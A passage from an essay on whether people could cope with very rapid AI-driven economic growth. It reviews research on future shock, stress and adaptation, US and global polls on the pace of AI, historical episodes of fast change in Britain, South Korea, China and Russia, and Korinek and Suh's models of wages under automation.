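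The reply's distinction also applies to AI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would change almost nobody's daily life, but a fairly ordinary model that can answer a company's phones might affect thousands of people. Exposure to future shock would therefore depend more on how fast AI's discoveries reach jobs, schools and homes than on how fast AI makes them.

Toffler predicted that accelerating change would cause an epidemic of disorientation. The epidemic didn't occur when he expected, but productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, so the predicted acceleration didn't occur then either. His failed prediction is therefore only weak evidence that people could cope with growth many times faster than today's.

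### How long does experience stay useful?

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa offers a more precise theory in *Social Acceleration* (2005, translated in 2013), which separates three kinds of speeding up. Technical acceleration means faster transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means jobs, habits and relationships don't last as long. The acceleration of the pace of life means people fit more into each day.

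Rosa argues that when technology speeds up tasks, people usually end up doing more rather than having more free time. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter but people write four times as many, they spend twice as long on correspondence. They then look for technology to save time, which changes how they work and live, and keeping up with those changes makes them busier again.

An important idea for understanding disorientation is the "contraction of the present", which Rosa takes from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. The present, in this sense, is the period over which past experience is a good guide to the future. It spanned generations where children took over their parents' farm or trade. Later, many people learned one occupation and kept it for life, and more recently they have expected to have several. For the Anthropic employees who change roles several times a year, the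 present is much shorter still.

Suppose a nurse's or an accountant's training stays useful for 30 years at today's rate of change. If everything in their field changed ten times as fast, the training would stay useful for three years, about as long as it takes to complete. Some skills that come with experience, such as judging people or staying calm in an emergency, would stay useful for longer. But older workers would lose much of the advantage from experience that normally makes up for slower learning.

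The evidence for Rosa's third kind of speeding up, in the pace of life, is mixed. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007) compared American time diaries and found that between 1965 and 2003 men gained about six to nine hours of leisure a week, and women about four to eight. People may still feel more rushed because there is so much more they could be doing. This is a reasonable defence of Rosa, but it makes the theory harder to test.

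### Does change itself make people ill?

Toffler did have a medical test in mind. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, he used a scale by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe that assigns points to events in a person's life. The death of a spouse scores 100, divorce 73, marriage 50, losing a job 47, moving to a different line of work 36 and Christmas 12. Holmes and Rahe published the scale in 1967, after asking about 400 people how much readjustment each event required. Good events count as well as bad ones, because the theory is that adjusting to any change wears people down. If that is right, even a beneficial technological boom would make people ill.

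Rahe and two colleagues tested the scale in 1970 on about 2,500 US Navy sailors. They added up each sailor's life changes for the six months before a voyage and counted illnesses on board. Sailors with higher scores fell ill more often, but the correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores accounted for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in illness. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening reviewed the wider research in *Life Events, Stress, and Illness* (1976) and found that correlations were usually below 0.3, which leaves more than 91 percent of the variation unexplained.

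Bad changes also seem to be more harmful than good ones. Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer (1975) scored them separately and found that undesirable events went along with depression and anxiety, while desirable ones hardly did. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of future shock, in which the amount of change alone causes the harm, so it is better to ask what people lose when things change.

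### Skills, plans, status and choices

Some people's skills lose value. David Deming and Kadeem Noray (2020) found that American graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science start out earning much more than other graduates, but more than half of this advantage disappears within ten years. They attribute this to how quickly the skills required in these jobs change. Many of these graduates remain well paid and content, so an outdated skill need not cause much distress if there is time to learn another.

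Uncertainty about plans can be stressful even before anything goes wrong. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who still has his job but can picture self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night. In a laboratory experiment by Archy de Berker and colleagues (2016), volunteers guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, and received a painful electric shock whenever there was one. They were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50 percent, even more than when they knew it was coming. Waiting a few seconds for a shock is very different from worrying about a career, but a study of German workers gives a similar result. Andreas Knabe and Steffen Rätzel (2011) found that past unemployment hurts people's wellbeing largely because it makes them expect to lose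 their jobs again.

Status is harder to separate from money, since people usually lose both together. Clemens Hetschko, Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) separated them by studying Germans who had been unemployed for a long time and then reached retirement. These people still had no job, and their incomes hardly changed, but they became considerably more satisfied with life when they went from being unemployed to being pensioners. In British data, Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurts less where more of the people nearby are also out of work.

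That last finding is mildly encouraging about AI. If AI took over a large part of all work, being without a job might be less humiliating than it is now, but people would also find it harder to get a new one.

Having to make too many decisions, which Toffler called "overchoice," now looks like the weakest of these explanations. In a grocery shop experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), 30 percent of customers who stopped at a tasting table with six jams later bought one, compared with 3 percent of those who stopped at a table with 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues (2010) combined the results of 50 experiments, the average effect of having more options was close to zero. Having many options can still be hard on people who don't know what they want, and someone choosing a degree in the middle of an AI boom may be in that position. Choosing a career is also much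 harder than choosing jam, because a mistake has more serious consequences.

### What people get used to

Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything has a respectable history in psychology. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22 people. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, but the accident victims were clearly less happy. The study is nonetheless often cited as proof that people always return to their usual level of happiness.

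Later studies with far more participants find that people adapt, but not completely. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller. So people who got much richer from an AI boom could expect some lasting benefit.

Losing a job can do lasting harm. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years for *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004). Life satisfaction dropped sharply when people became unemployed and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level even after they found new work. People who had lost a job before reacted just as badly the next time. This is evidence against the idea that workers could get used to changing careers every few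 years, at least if each change began with losing a job.

The harm shows up in death rates as well as in survey answers. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who had held their jobs for years before losing them in large layoffs. In the year after the job loss, their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. Poor health is unlikely to be why most of them lost their jobs, because whole plants were shrinking.

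Recovery also takes time. In the same German survey, people whose husband or wife had died took about eight years on average to get close to their former level of satisfaction. Unemployment and bereavement are very different, but faster computers wouldn't speed up recovery from either. If a century of technological change happened in a decade, eight years would bring eighty years' worth of it, and people could still be recovering from one upheaval when the next arrived.

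How much of this would apply to an AI boom depends on what happens to workers. Someone who moves to a new role at the same company, as Clark's colleagues do, avoids most of the effects the unemployment studies measure, but a truck driver in his late fifties whose whole occupation disappears does not.

### Why growth keeps surprising people

People also find rapid growth hard to foresee. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked volunteers to continue a series of numbers or a graph that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give an answer less than a tenth of the correct one. The faster the series grew, the worse they did. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

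People often mistakenly expect an economy to grow by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. At today's growth rates, the mistake hardly matters.

| Growth per year | Size after ten years if people add the same amount each year | Actual size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.20 times | 1.22 times |
| 5% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3 times | 6.2 times |
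| 30% | 4 times | 13.8 times |

At 2 percent growth, someone who thinks this way can plan well for retirement. At 30 percent, the economy ends up more than three times as big as they expected. People's plans for careers, savings and school places would be badly wrong if they were based on the smaller economy they expected, even though growth had been steady.

Joris Lammers and two colleagues found in 2020 that Americans underestimated how fast the coronavirus was spreading, and that correcting the error increased support for social distancing. In his lecture, Clark compares people who dismiss AI to governments that reacted too late to the virus. The pace of AI seems to be surprising people in a similar way. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a YouGov poll in which 51 percent said AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

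This bias is consistent with Altman's view of progress. People who expect too little are surprised, get used to what they have, and then underestimate the next few years again. They might feel calm most of the time and still be badly prepared.

### When everybody's life changes at once

Most of these studies follow individuals whose own lives changed while society stayed much the same. The psychologist Roxane de la Sablonnière studies what happens when society itself changes. *Toward a Psychology of Social Change* (2017) distinguishes dramatic social change from stability and from slow, incremental change. Dramatic change has four features: it happens fast, disrupts a society's institutions, breaks down the norms people use to judge how to behave, and threatens their sense of who they are as a group.

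By this definition, rapid economic growth need not be dramatic social change. If medicines and computers improved tenfold while schools, jobs and family life went on as before, the change would have only one of the four features, a rapid pace. Growth that made most paid work unnecessary could easily have all four, because work gives people a daily routine and a place in society as well as an income. The breakdown of norms is close to what Toffler meant by lost cues, and it may explain why a change that affects everyone can be harder to cope with than a private misfortune. Somebody who loses a job in a stable society can ask others how they coped, but when the whole labour market is new, nobody has that experience yet.

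De la Sablonnière and her colleagues have studied people in Russia, Mongolia and Kyrgyzstan after communist rule ended, focusing on whether they feel worse off than other groups or than in the past. Understanding how whole societies fared in such periods takes history as much as psychology.

The pandemic is the best recent test of how quickly people recover when everyone's routine changes at once. Eric Robinson and colleagues (2022) combined 65 studies that had measured people's mental health before and during 2020. Symptoms such as anxiety and depression rose slightly in March and April, then fell, and by the middle of the year they were close to where they had been. This resilience is stronger evidence for Altman's side than anything about chatbots. But most people expected the disruption to end, and many governments replaced part of people's lost income. An AI boom might offer neither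 comfort, since it would be meant to continue.

### What people think of the pace of AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Roughly eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control.

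The result doesn't depend much on the wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure for February, 63 percent, even though Pew offered a "not sure" option and 16 percent chose it. Without that option, most of them would apparently have said that the pace was right or too slow.

Americans also view AI in general more negatively than positively. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys that chose their participants at random. The questions differ, and many people choose a middle answer when they can, but negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five. In one, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 percent expected the reverse. Strong views are also mostly negative, with 17 percent calling AI extremely bad for society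 and 2 percent extremely good.

Pew Research Center has asked Americans about their concern over AI every year since 2021, and *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that it has increased. If people were getting used to AI, their concern should have faded as it became familiar.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
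|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and has hardly changed since, although the technology has improved enormously. This doesn't fit growing panic or growing comfort overall, but some people may have calmed down while others became worried.

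Gallup found that 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. Familiarity with AI rose in every age group over this period, so it has not been enough to reassure people. Young adults may have become more negative because they have the most career left to plan.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that people in Asia and Latin America tend to be excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans tend to be nervous. Across the 32 countries surveyed, about as many people are excited as nervous, and people are often both. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism outweighed concern overall, despite high levels of worry in the West. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) notes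 that rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West."

Some of the difference may come from recent experience of growth. In a country where incomes have doubled within fifteen or twenty years, people have seen fast change make them richer. People in a rich country that grows at 2 percent may have more to lose and less reason to expect a share of the gains. The surveys can't confirm this, and rich and poor countries also differ in age, politics and trust in companies.

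### What the polls miss

People can think AI is moving too fast without feeling disoriented. The truck driver who fears for his job and a retired professor who worries about AI escaping human control could both give that answer, though perhaps only one of them is losing sleep. Politics affects the answers too. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too quickly," at a time when a Republican president opposed slowing AI down. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap in late May, 71 to 66 percent. Democrats and Republicans use much the same AI, so the 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll probably doesn't reflect a difference in how disorienting they find it.

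People can also hold an opinion on something they rarely think about. Eileen Yam, who studies public attitudes to AI at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that on some questions around a fifth of them say they are not sure. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent of Americans said they were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but some of them may think about it only when asked.

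To find out whether AI is causing distress, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, as the German unemployment study did. They would measure sleep, anxiety and satisfaction before and after AI changed someone's job, and compare the results with those of people whose jobs had stayed the same. They would also need to record whether each person lost income, status or only a familiar routine, since the older research suggests that these losses do very different amounts of harm.

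## How did people fare in earlier periods of very fast change?

No society has lived through growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, but several have changed fast enough to show what can go wrong. The table gives approximate annual growth in output per person (per worker for Britain).

| Place and period | Growth per year | What happened to people |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | 0.6% | Wages rose slowly, and some trades collapsed |
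| South Korea, 1960–1995 | 7% | Incomes rose tenfold and birth rates plunged |
| China, 1990–2010 | 8% | Life satisfaction fell, then partly recovered |
| Russia, 1990–1998 | −7% | Men's life expectancy fell by about six years |
| US towns competing with Chinese imports, 1990–2007 | 2% (whole country) | Local employment stayed low for a decade or more |

The fastest-growing economies didn't have the worst outcomes, so the speed of growth can't be the whole explanation.

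### Britain's slow revolution

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that British industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Allen (2009) largely agrees about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

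In Allen's model, the pause was part of the growth process. The new technology needed machines and factories, and capital was scarce, so profits rose from about a fifth of national income to more than two fifths. Property owners did the saving, and their profits paid for more factories. Once the country had enough capital, wages rose with productivity. Other historians put more weight on bad luck, such as the wars with Napoleon and the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846.

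Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes Allen's figures, calculating that output per worker rose by 39 percent between 1780 and 1840 and that real wages rose by 18 percent on Allen's own cost-of-living index. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate wage growth at 35 percent, and Gregory Clark estimates it at 46.5 percent, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's wage series convincing.

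They also disagree about who gained. Allen finds that workers' share of national income fell from about 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860. Crafts finds that it rose to 60 percent, and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Wages could keep up with the value of what workers produced and still buy little more, because British factories made goods such as cotton cloth, which became much cheaper, while workers spent their wages on a different mix of things. Frey and others have used Engels' pause as a warning about AI, but if Crafts is right, it is a poor example of machines shifting income from workers to owners.

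Britain grew slowly on either account. Crafts puts productivity growth at a little under 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. The population was growing about three times as fast as before. In earlier centuries that would have cut wages by about a quarter, so new technology may have prevented a fall in living standards.

Towns changed much faster than incomes. Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 235,000 in 1841, according to the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*. In 1811–20, life expectancy at birth was 32.5 years in large towns and 43.3 in the countryside. By the 1860s, it had risen by only half a year in large towns. Wage figures don't include this harm from moving to a factory town.

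### The Luddites

Averages also don't show what happened to particular trades. From 1811 to 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England smashed machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

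The Luddites were reacting to more than new technology. The knitting frames they broke in Nottinghamshire had been invented in the 16th century, and many of their complaints were about employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods while paying workers less. War had closed export markets, and bread was expensive. The Economics Observatory dates the take-off in British productivity to about 1820, after the Luddite attacks had ended.

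But they were right to worry about their trades. The historian Eric Hobsbawm reports that a handloom weaver in Bolton earned 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and less than 6 shillings by the early 1830s. Wages across the country eventually rose, but many weavers didn't live to benefit.

Workers seem to have resisted new machines less when they had other jobs to go to. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) studied the riots of 1830, in which farm workers across southern England destroyed threshing machines. Parishes that had the machines were much more likely to riot, but the effect was weaker where workers could find jobs in nearby manufacturing towns.

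### South Korea's compressed modernity

South Korea grew about ten times as fast as industrialising Britain. By Angus Maddison's estimates, income per person rose roughly tenfold between 1960 and the mid-1990s, an increase that took the United States about 140 years. The share of Koreans living in towns and cities rose from 28 percent in 1960 to 74 percent in 1990.

The sociologist Chang Kyung-Sup calls this "compressed modernity". Economic, political and cultural changes that took centuries elsewhere happened within one lifetime, so old and new ways of living existed side by side, often in the same household. Chang argues that families bore much of the strain. The state spent its money on industry and left families to pay for schooling and care for the old. Later generations came to see marriage and children as a risk, because family ties carried so many obligations.

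Birth rates fit this account. Korean women had about six children each in 1960, fewer than two by the mid-1980s, and 0.72 in 2023. In *Babies and the Macroeconomy* (2024), Claudia Goldin compares 12 rich countries and finds that those that grew very rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s after long stagnation, including Korea, Japan, Italy and Spain, later had the lowest birth rates. She attributes this to women's opportunities changing faster than expectations about who does the housework. This is some of the best evidence that speed itself matters, because these countries ended up with much the same technology and incomes as those that developed gradually. But 12 countries is a small sample, and the fast growers also had more traditional families to begin with.

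Suicide is harder to attribute to the boom. The official rate was only 7.6 per 100,000 people in 1990, after three decades of rapid growth, although early statistics probably missed some cases. It jumped from 13.1 to 18.4 between 1997 and 1998, when a financial crisis more than doubled unemployment. After a brief fall, it reached 31.7 in 2011, by which time the economy was growing much more slowly.

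Some of this could be a delayed effect of compression. Around 2010 the suicide rate among Koreans over 80 was more than 100 per 100,000, and nearly half of those over 65 were poor by Korean standards. Many had spent their savings on their children's education and expected their children to support them. That custom weakened before a public pension could replace it. The national scheme began only in 1988, too late for them to earn much of a pension.

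Koreans today are only moderately satisfied with their lives. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 6.04 out of 10 for 2023–2025, slightly below China's, although China is much poorer.

### Richer and less satisfied in China

China is the best test of whether fast growth makes people more satisfied, because researchers have survey data from near the start of its boom. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) finds that average life satisfaction fell by 0.76 points on a ten-point scale between 1990 and 2001, then partly recovered. Income per person had quadrupled by 2009, which should have raised satisfaction by 0.6 to 1 point, judging by the difference between rich and poor countries.

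Life satisfaction fell most among poorer people, although incomes rose in every group. In 1990, 68 percent of the top third by income and 65 percent of the bottom third gave their lives a score of at least seven. By 2007, the shares were 71 percent and 42 percent.

*Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015*, a follow-up by Easterlin, Wang and Wang, attributes the fall in satisfaction to unemployment and the loss of the safety net. In 1990 state companies gave most urban workers a job for life, housing, health care and a pension. The government then restructured these companies, and between 1992–93 and 2004 about 50 million of their 78 million workers lost their jobs. Unemployment rose from near zero to more than 10 percent, and satisfaction was lowest when unemployment was highest.

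The timing makes several other explanations less likely. Income inequality and coal burning both kept rising after 2005, while satisfaction recovered. Growth doesn't explain the pattern either. The economy was growing considerably faster in 2002 than in 2014, yet 48 percent of Chinese people described it as bad in 2002, compared with 6 percent in 2014.

Eastern Europe's economies also restructured in the 1990s, but their output collapsed while China's soared. Satisfaction fell by an average of 0.91 points in six of these countries, not much more than in China. Mass layoffs and lost benefits, which occurred in both regions, are more plausible causes of the decline than either growth or recession.

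The starting figure of 7.29 for China in 1990 is questionable. Deaton (2008) points out in *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World* that early rounds of that survey reached mostly literate, urban people in China, who were probably more satisfied than average. Easterlin and colleagues reply that every income and occupational group scored above seven, and that Russians had given almost the same answer before their transition. Even if the 1990 figure is too high, three other surveys that began in the 1990s also show a low point in 2000–2005.

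By 2012, satisfaction in the 1990 series was back up to 6.85. Helliwell and colleagues list China among the countries with the largest gains since 2006–2010, a period in which its income per person more than doubled. So satisfaction in China has both fallen and risen during fast growth.

Some of the people who gained from the boom were unhappy too. In *Happiness and health in China*, Graham, Zhou and Zhang find that unhappiness and reported mental health problems were most common among city dwellers, the better educated, private-sector workers and people who said they had too little rest. This is hard to reconcile with Easterlin's finding that the poor and less educated suffered most. Part of the explanation may be that some groups lacked security and others lacked time.

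### The paradox of unhappy growth

People in richer countries are more satisfied, but at any given level of income, people in faster-growing countries seem to be less so. The economists Carol Graham and Eduardo Lora named this broader pattern the "paradox of unhappy growth". Lora and Chaparro (2008), in *The Conflictive Relationship between Satisfaction and Income*, found it in a survey of 130 countries, and the loss of satisfaction was greater in richer and more urban societies. Lora suggests that growth raises people's expectations faster than governments can meet them.

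Deaton found the same pattern in the same survey, but much of it came from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where economies were growing quickly in the early 2000s as they recovered from collapse and people were still very dissatisfied. Without these countries, the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

The comparison can also mislead. If two countries have the same income today, the one that has grown faster must have been poorer a few years ago. Its people may have less saved and worse housing, and so be less satisfied, even if growth has only helped them. A fairer test is whether satisfaction rises as a country grows. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, find that it does, and that it tends to rise faster in countries that grow faster. A later Spanish-language paper, *Bienestar subjetivo y crecimiento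 económico*, tests and rejects inequality as an explanation for the paradox, but finds that the paradox disappears when it compares growth with changes in satisfaction.

The most recent test, *Economic growth and happiness* (Clancy 2026), compares 147 countries in 2019 and suggests that any loss of satisfaction from fast growth is small. Each extra percentage point of annual growth over the previous 15 years went with satisfaction about 0.06 points lower than a country's income would predict. But an extra point of growth for 15 years also makes people about 16 percent richer, which by Clancy's estimates raises satisfaction by about 0.11 points, so people in the faster-growing country would still be more satisfied overall. The penalty is also inconsistent, since growth over the previous eight years had a negative effect in 2011 and none in 2019.

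None of these countries grew at anything like 20 percent a year for long, so the studies can't rule out a larger penalty at that speed.

### Deaths after the Soviet collapse

Russia's economy changed very fast in the 1990s without growing. The government freed most prices in January 1992 and sold off thousands of state companies within a few years, while output per person fell by about 40 percent. Men's life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Tamara Men and colleagues (2003) estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died in middle age between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 death rates.

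Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in deaths after communism was caused by the economic changes. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) compared post-communist countries and found that rapid mass privatisation was associated with a 13 percent rise in deaths among working-age men. The association was much weaker where many people belonged to churches, unions or clubs. Other economists found that this result depended heavily on how the calculation was set up. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) attributed much of the rise to the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking. The campaign had kept deaths unusually low in the late 1980s, and many heavy drinkers died after it ended.

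Poland's experience suggests that fast reform alone wasn't enough to cause a large rise in deaths. Poland freed prices and opened its economy almost overnight in 1990, and unemployment rose sharply. But men's life expectancy fell by less than a year and by 1995 was higher than before the reforms. Poland's recession was shorter than Russia's, and its government spent heavily on pensions and unemployment benefits.

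Older people in the former communist countries were still unhappy many years later. In 2006, Russians aged 15 to 19 rated their lives 5.95 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.28 for those 65 and over. Deaton suggests that older people had been more content with their old lives and couldn't expect to live long enough to see things improve. Several of these countries have done better since, and Helliwell and colleagues report that the five largest gains in satisfaction since 2006–2010 are all in central and eastern Europe.

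### American towns and Chinese imports

China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from about 2 percent in 1991 to 19 percent in 2013. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas where factories made the same goods as China, such as furniture and toys, with areas where they didn't. Between 1990 and 2007, the areas competing with China lost more manufacturing jobs and had lower wages, and more people there claimed disability and other benefits. These benefits replaced only a small part of the lost income.

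Few workers moved, although many economists had expected them to move or to find other jobs fairly quickly. In a 2021 follow-up, the same three economists found that employment and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after import competition had stopped increasing. Newer work by Autor and several co-authors finds that total employment in these places did eventually recover, but mostly because young people and immigrants took jobs in services. Most of the former factory workers didn't share in the recovery.

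The shock was small nationally. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated that it eliminated at most 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, or about 200,000 a year, while American employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year. It did so much harm because the losses were concentrated in particular towns, where laid-off workers needed new jobs at the same time as local shops were losing customers. An AI shock that affected office workers in every city could do less damage to any one place, but those workers might have fewer places to look for work.

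### Does prosperity unsettle people?

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *Suicide* (1897) that sudden prosperity is as dangerous as sudden poverty. Society normally limits what people want by teaching them what someone in their position can expect. In a boom, those limits disappear, people want more than they can ever get, and some despair. He called this lack of limits "anomie" and noted that suicides had risen in newly unified Italy as its economy grew.

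Later evidence mostly contradicts the claim about prosperity. Feijun Luo and colleagues (2011) found that the American suicide rate generally rose in recessions and fell in expansions between 1928 and 2007. South Korea's suicide rate was low when its economy was growing fastest and jumped during its worst crisis.

Graham and Pinto write that reported suicides in China increased during the boom of the 1990s, to one of the highest rates in the world. This seems to support Durkheim, but mass layoffs happened at the same time, and the suicide rate later fell while growth continued. Michael Phillips and colleagues (2002) estimated a rate of 23 per 100,000 for 1995–1999, whereas Chong-Wen Wang and colleagues (2014) estimated 9.8 for 2009–2011. One likely reason for the fall is that many young women left villages where they had faced family conflict and had easy access to lethal pesticides. If so,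 rapid growth helped to prevent suicides.

Durkheim's idea about rising wants has held up better. Easterlin and colleagues think higher aspirations cancelled out much of what Chinese workers gained from higher pay, and Lora makes a similar argument about growth in general. But wanting more than they have usually just leaves people less satisfied than they might be, which is a much milder problem than the one Durkheim described.

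### How fast can an occupation shrink?

In most of these cases, the harm was more closely tied to lost jobs and benefits than to growth or inequality. But speed can matter, because it affects how many people lose their jobs. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of the workers in an occupation retire each year. When an occupation shrinks more slowly than that, employers can simply hire fewer young people, but when it shrinks much faster, they have to lay people off.

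American farm work shrank by roughly 1 percent a year between 1910 and 1950, and much of the adjustment happened as farmers' children chose other jobs. Employment fell much faster in the painful cases. American manufacturing employment fell by about 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. The number of British handloom weavers fell by about 8 percent a year between 1830 and 1850, and jobs in Chinese state companies fell at about the same rate during the restructuring. An occupation that AI halved in five years would shrink by about 13 percent a year.

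South Korea avoided this during its boom because factories hired people as fast as they left the farms. Unemployment was below 3 percent in the early 1990s. An AI boom might not create jobs for people in the same way. But rich countries would start it with pensions and unemployment insurance that Korea and China lacked, which could soften the effects of job losses.

### Growth with a visible destination

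South Korea and China were catching up with richer countries, so people there knew roughly what to expect. Korean officials could study how Japan had built its steel and car industries. A family in Seoul in 1975 could reasonably expect that a son who trained as an engineer would find work for decades. Even people who disliked the changes had some idea of what a richer Korea would be like. With AI, there is no country 20 years ahead to study, and parents can't tell which skills their children will need.

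Catch-up growth brought surprises too. Copying other countries' factories did little to help Korea's planners predict how families would change. They had spent decades encouraging smaller families, but they didn't foresee that the birth rate would fall far below that of any country Korea had copied.

Growth of 30 percent a year would also be faster than Korea's, raising incomes tenfold in under nine years instead of 35. A Korean who started work in 1960 had most of a career to adjust, and the next generation grew up with the new conditions. Within nine years, the same workers would have to make the whole adjustment themselves.

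Britain is the only one of these countries that industrialised without an example to show its people what an industrial society would look like, but they had much longer to find out. Britain's output per worker took 60 years to rise by 46 percent. At 30 percent growth a year, the same rise would take about 17 months.

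## Who would gain and who would lose income?

A boom driven by AI would probably make owners of capital richer, but wages could rise or fall. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share (workers' share of national income). If output per worker doubles while the labour share halves, the average wage stays the same. According to Allen, a falling labour share held back British wages for decades in the early 19th century.

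Automation pushes wages both down and up. If AI takes over bookkeeping, former bookkeepers compete for other jobs, which lowers wages in those jobs. But cheaper bookkeeping also lets companies expand, so they need more people for the tasks AI can't do.

Who gains depends partly on how quickly people can add capital. If chips and data centres are scarce, companies bid up their price, and the owners of that capital collect most of the savings from AI. If people can keep building them at the old cost, competition lowers the price of services such as bookkeeping, so wages buy more. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, AI does 12 percent of the economy's tasks and cuts the cost of each by about a third. Wages end up 5.5 percent higher than without AI if capital can expand freely, but only 1.9 percent higher if it expands more slowly.

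### Wages when machines can do nearly everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens as automation nears completion. In a simple example using its formula, an economy has one worker for every nine machines, a machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The number of machines stays fixed while they become able to do more kinds of work.

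| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

At first, workers get most of the gains, because they can concentrate on the tasks that only people can do. Wages peak when machines can do just under 70 percent of tasks. Beyond that, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, so wages can collapse even while there are still tasks that no machine can do. At 90 percent, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

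In practice, people would build more machines as automation made them more profitable, which would make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With their parameters, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year, when the share shrinks by 9 percent a year. If the share shrinks by 15 percent a year, wages grow by only 6 percent. If it shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, which would halve it in under four years, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse.

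These figures depend on people always keeping some tasks. If machines become able to do every task, wages collapse however much people save. In Korinek and Suh's main scenario for artificial general intelligence, full automation takes 20 years. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, while wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. With their starting values, the final wage is about 64 percent below the initial one. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

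The 18 percent growth rate is an illustration, not a forecast. It follows from assuming that capital produces half its own value each year and that people reinvest 56 percent of output. If capital produced only a third of its value each year, growth would be about 10 percent under the same assumptions about how people save.

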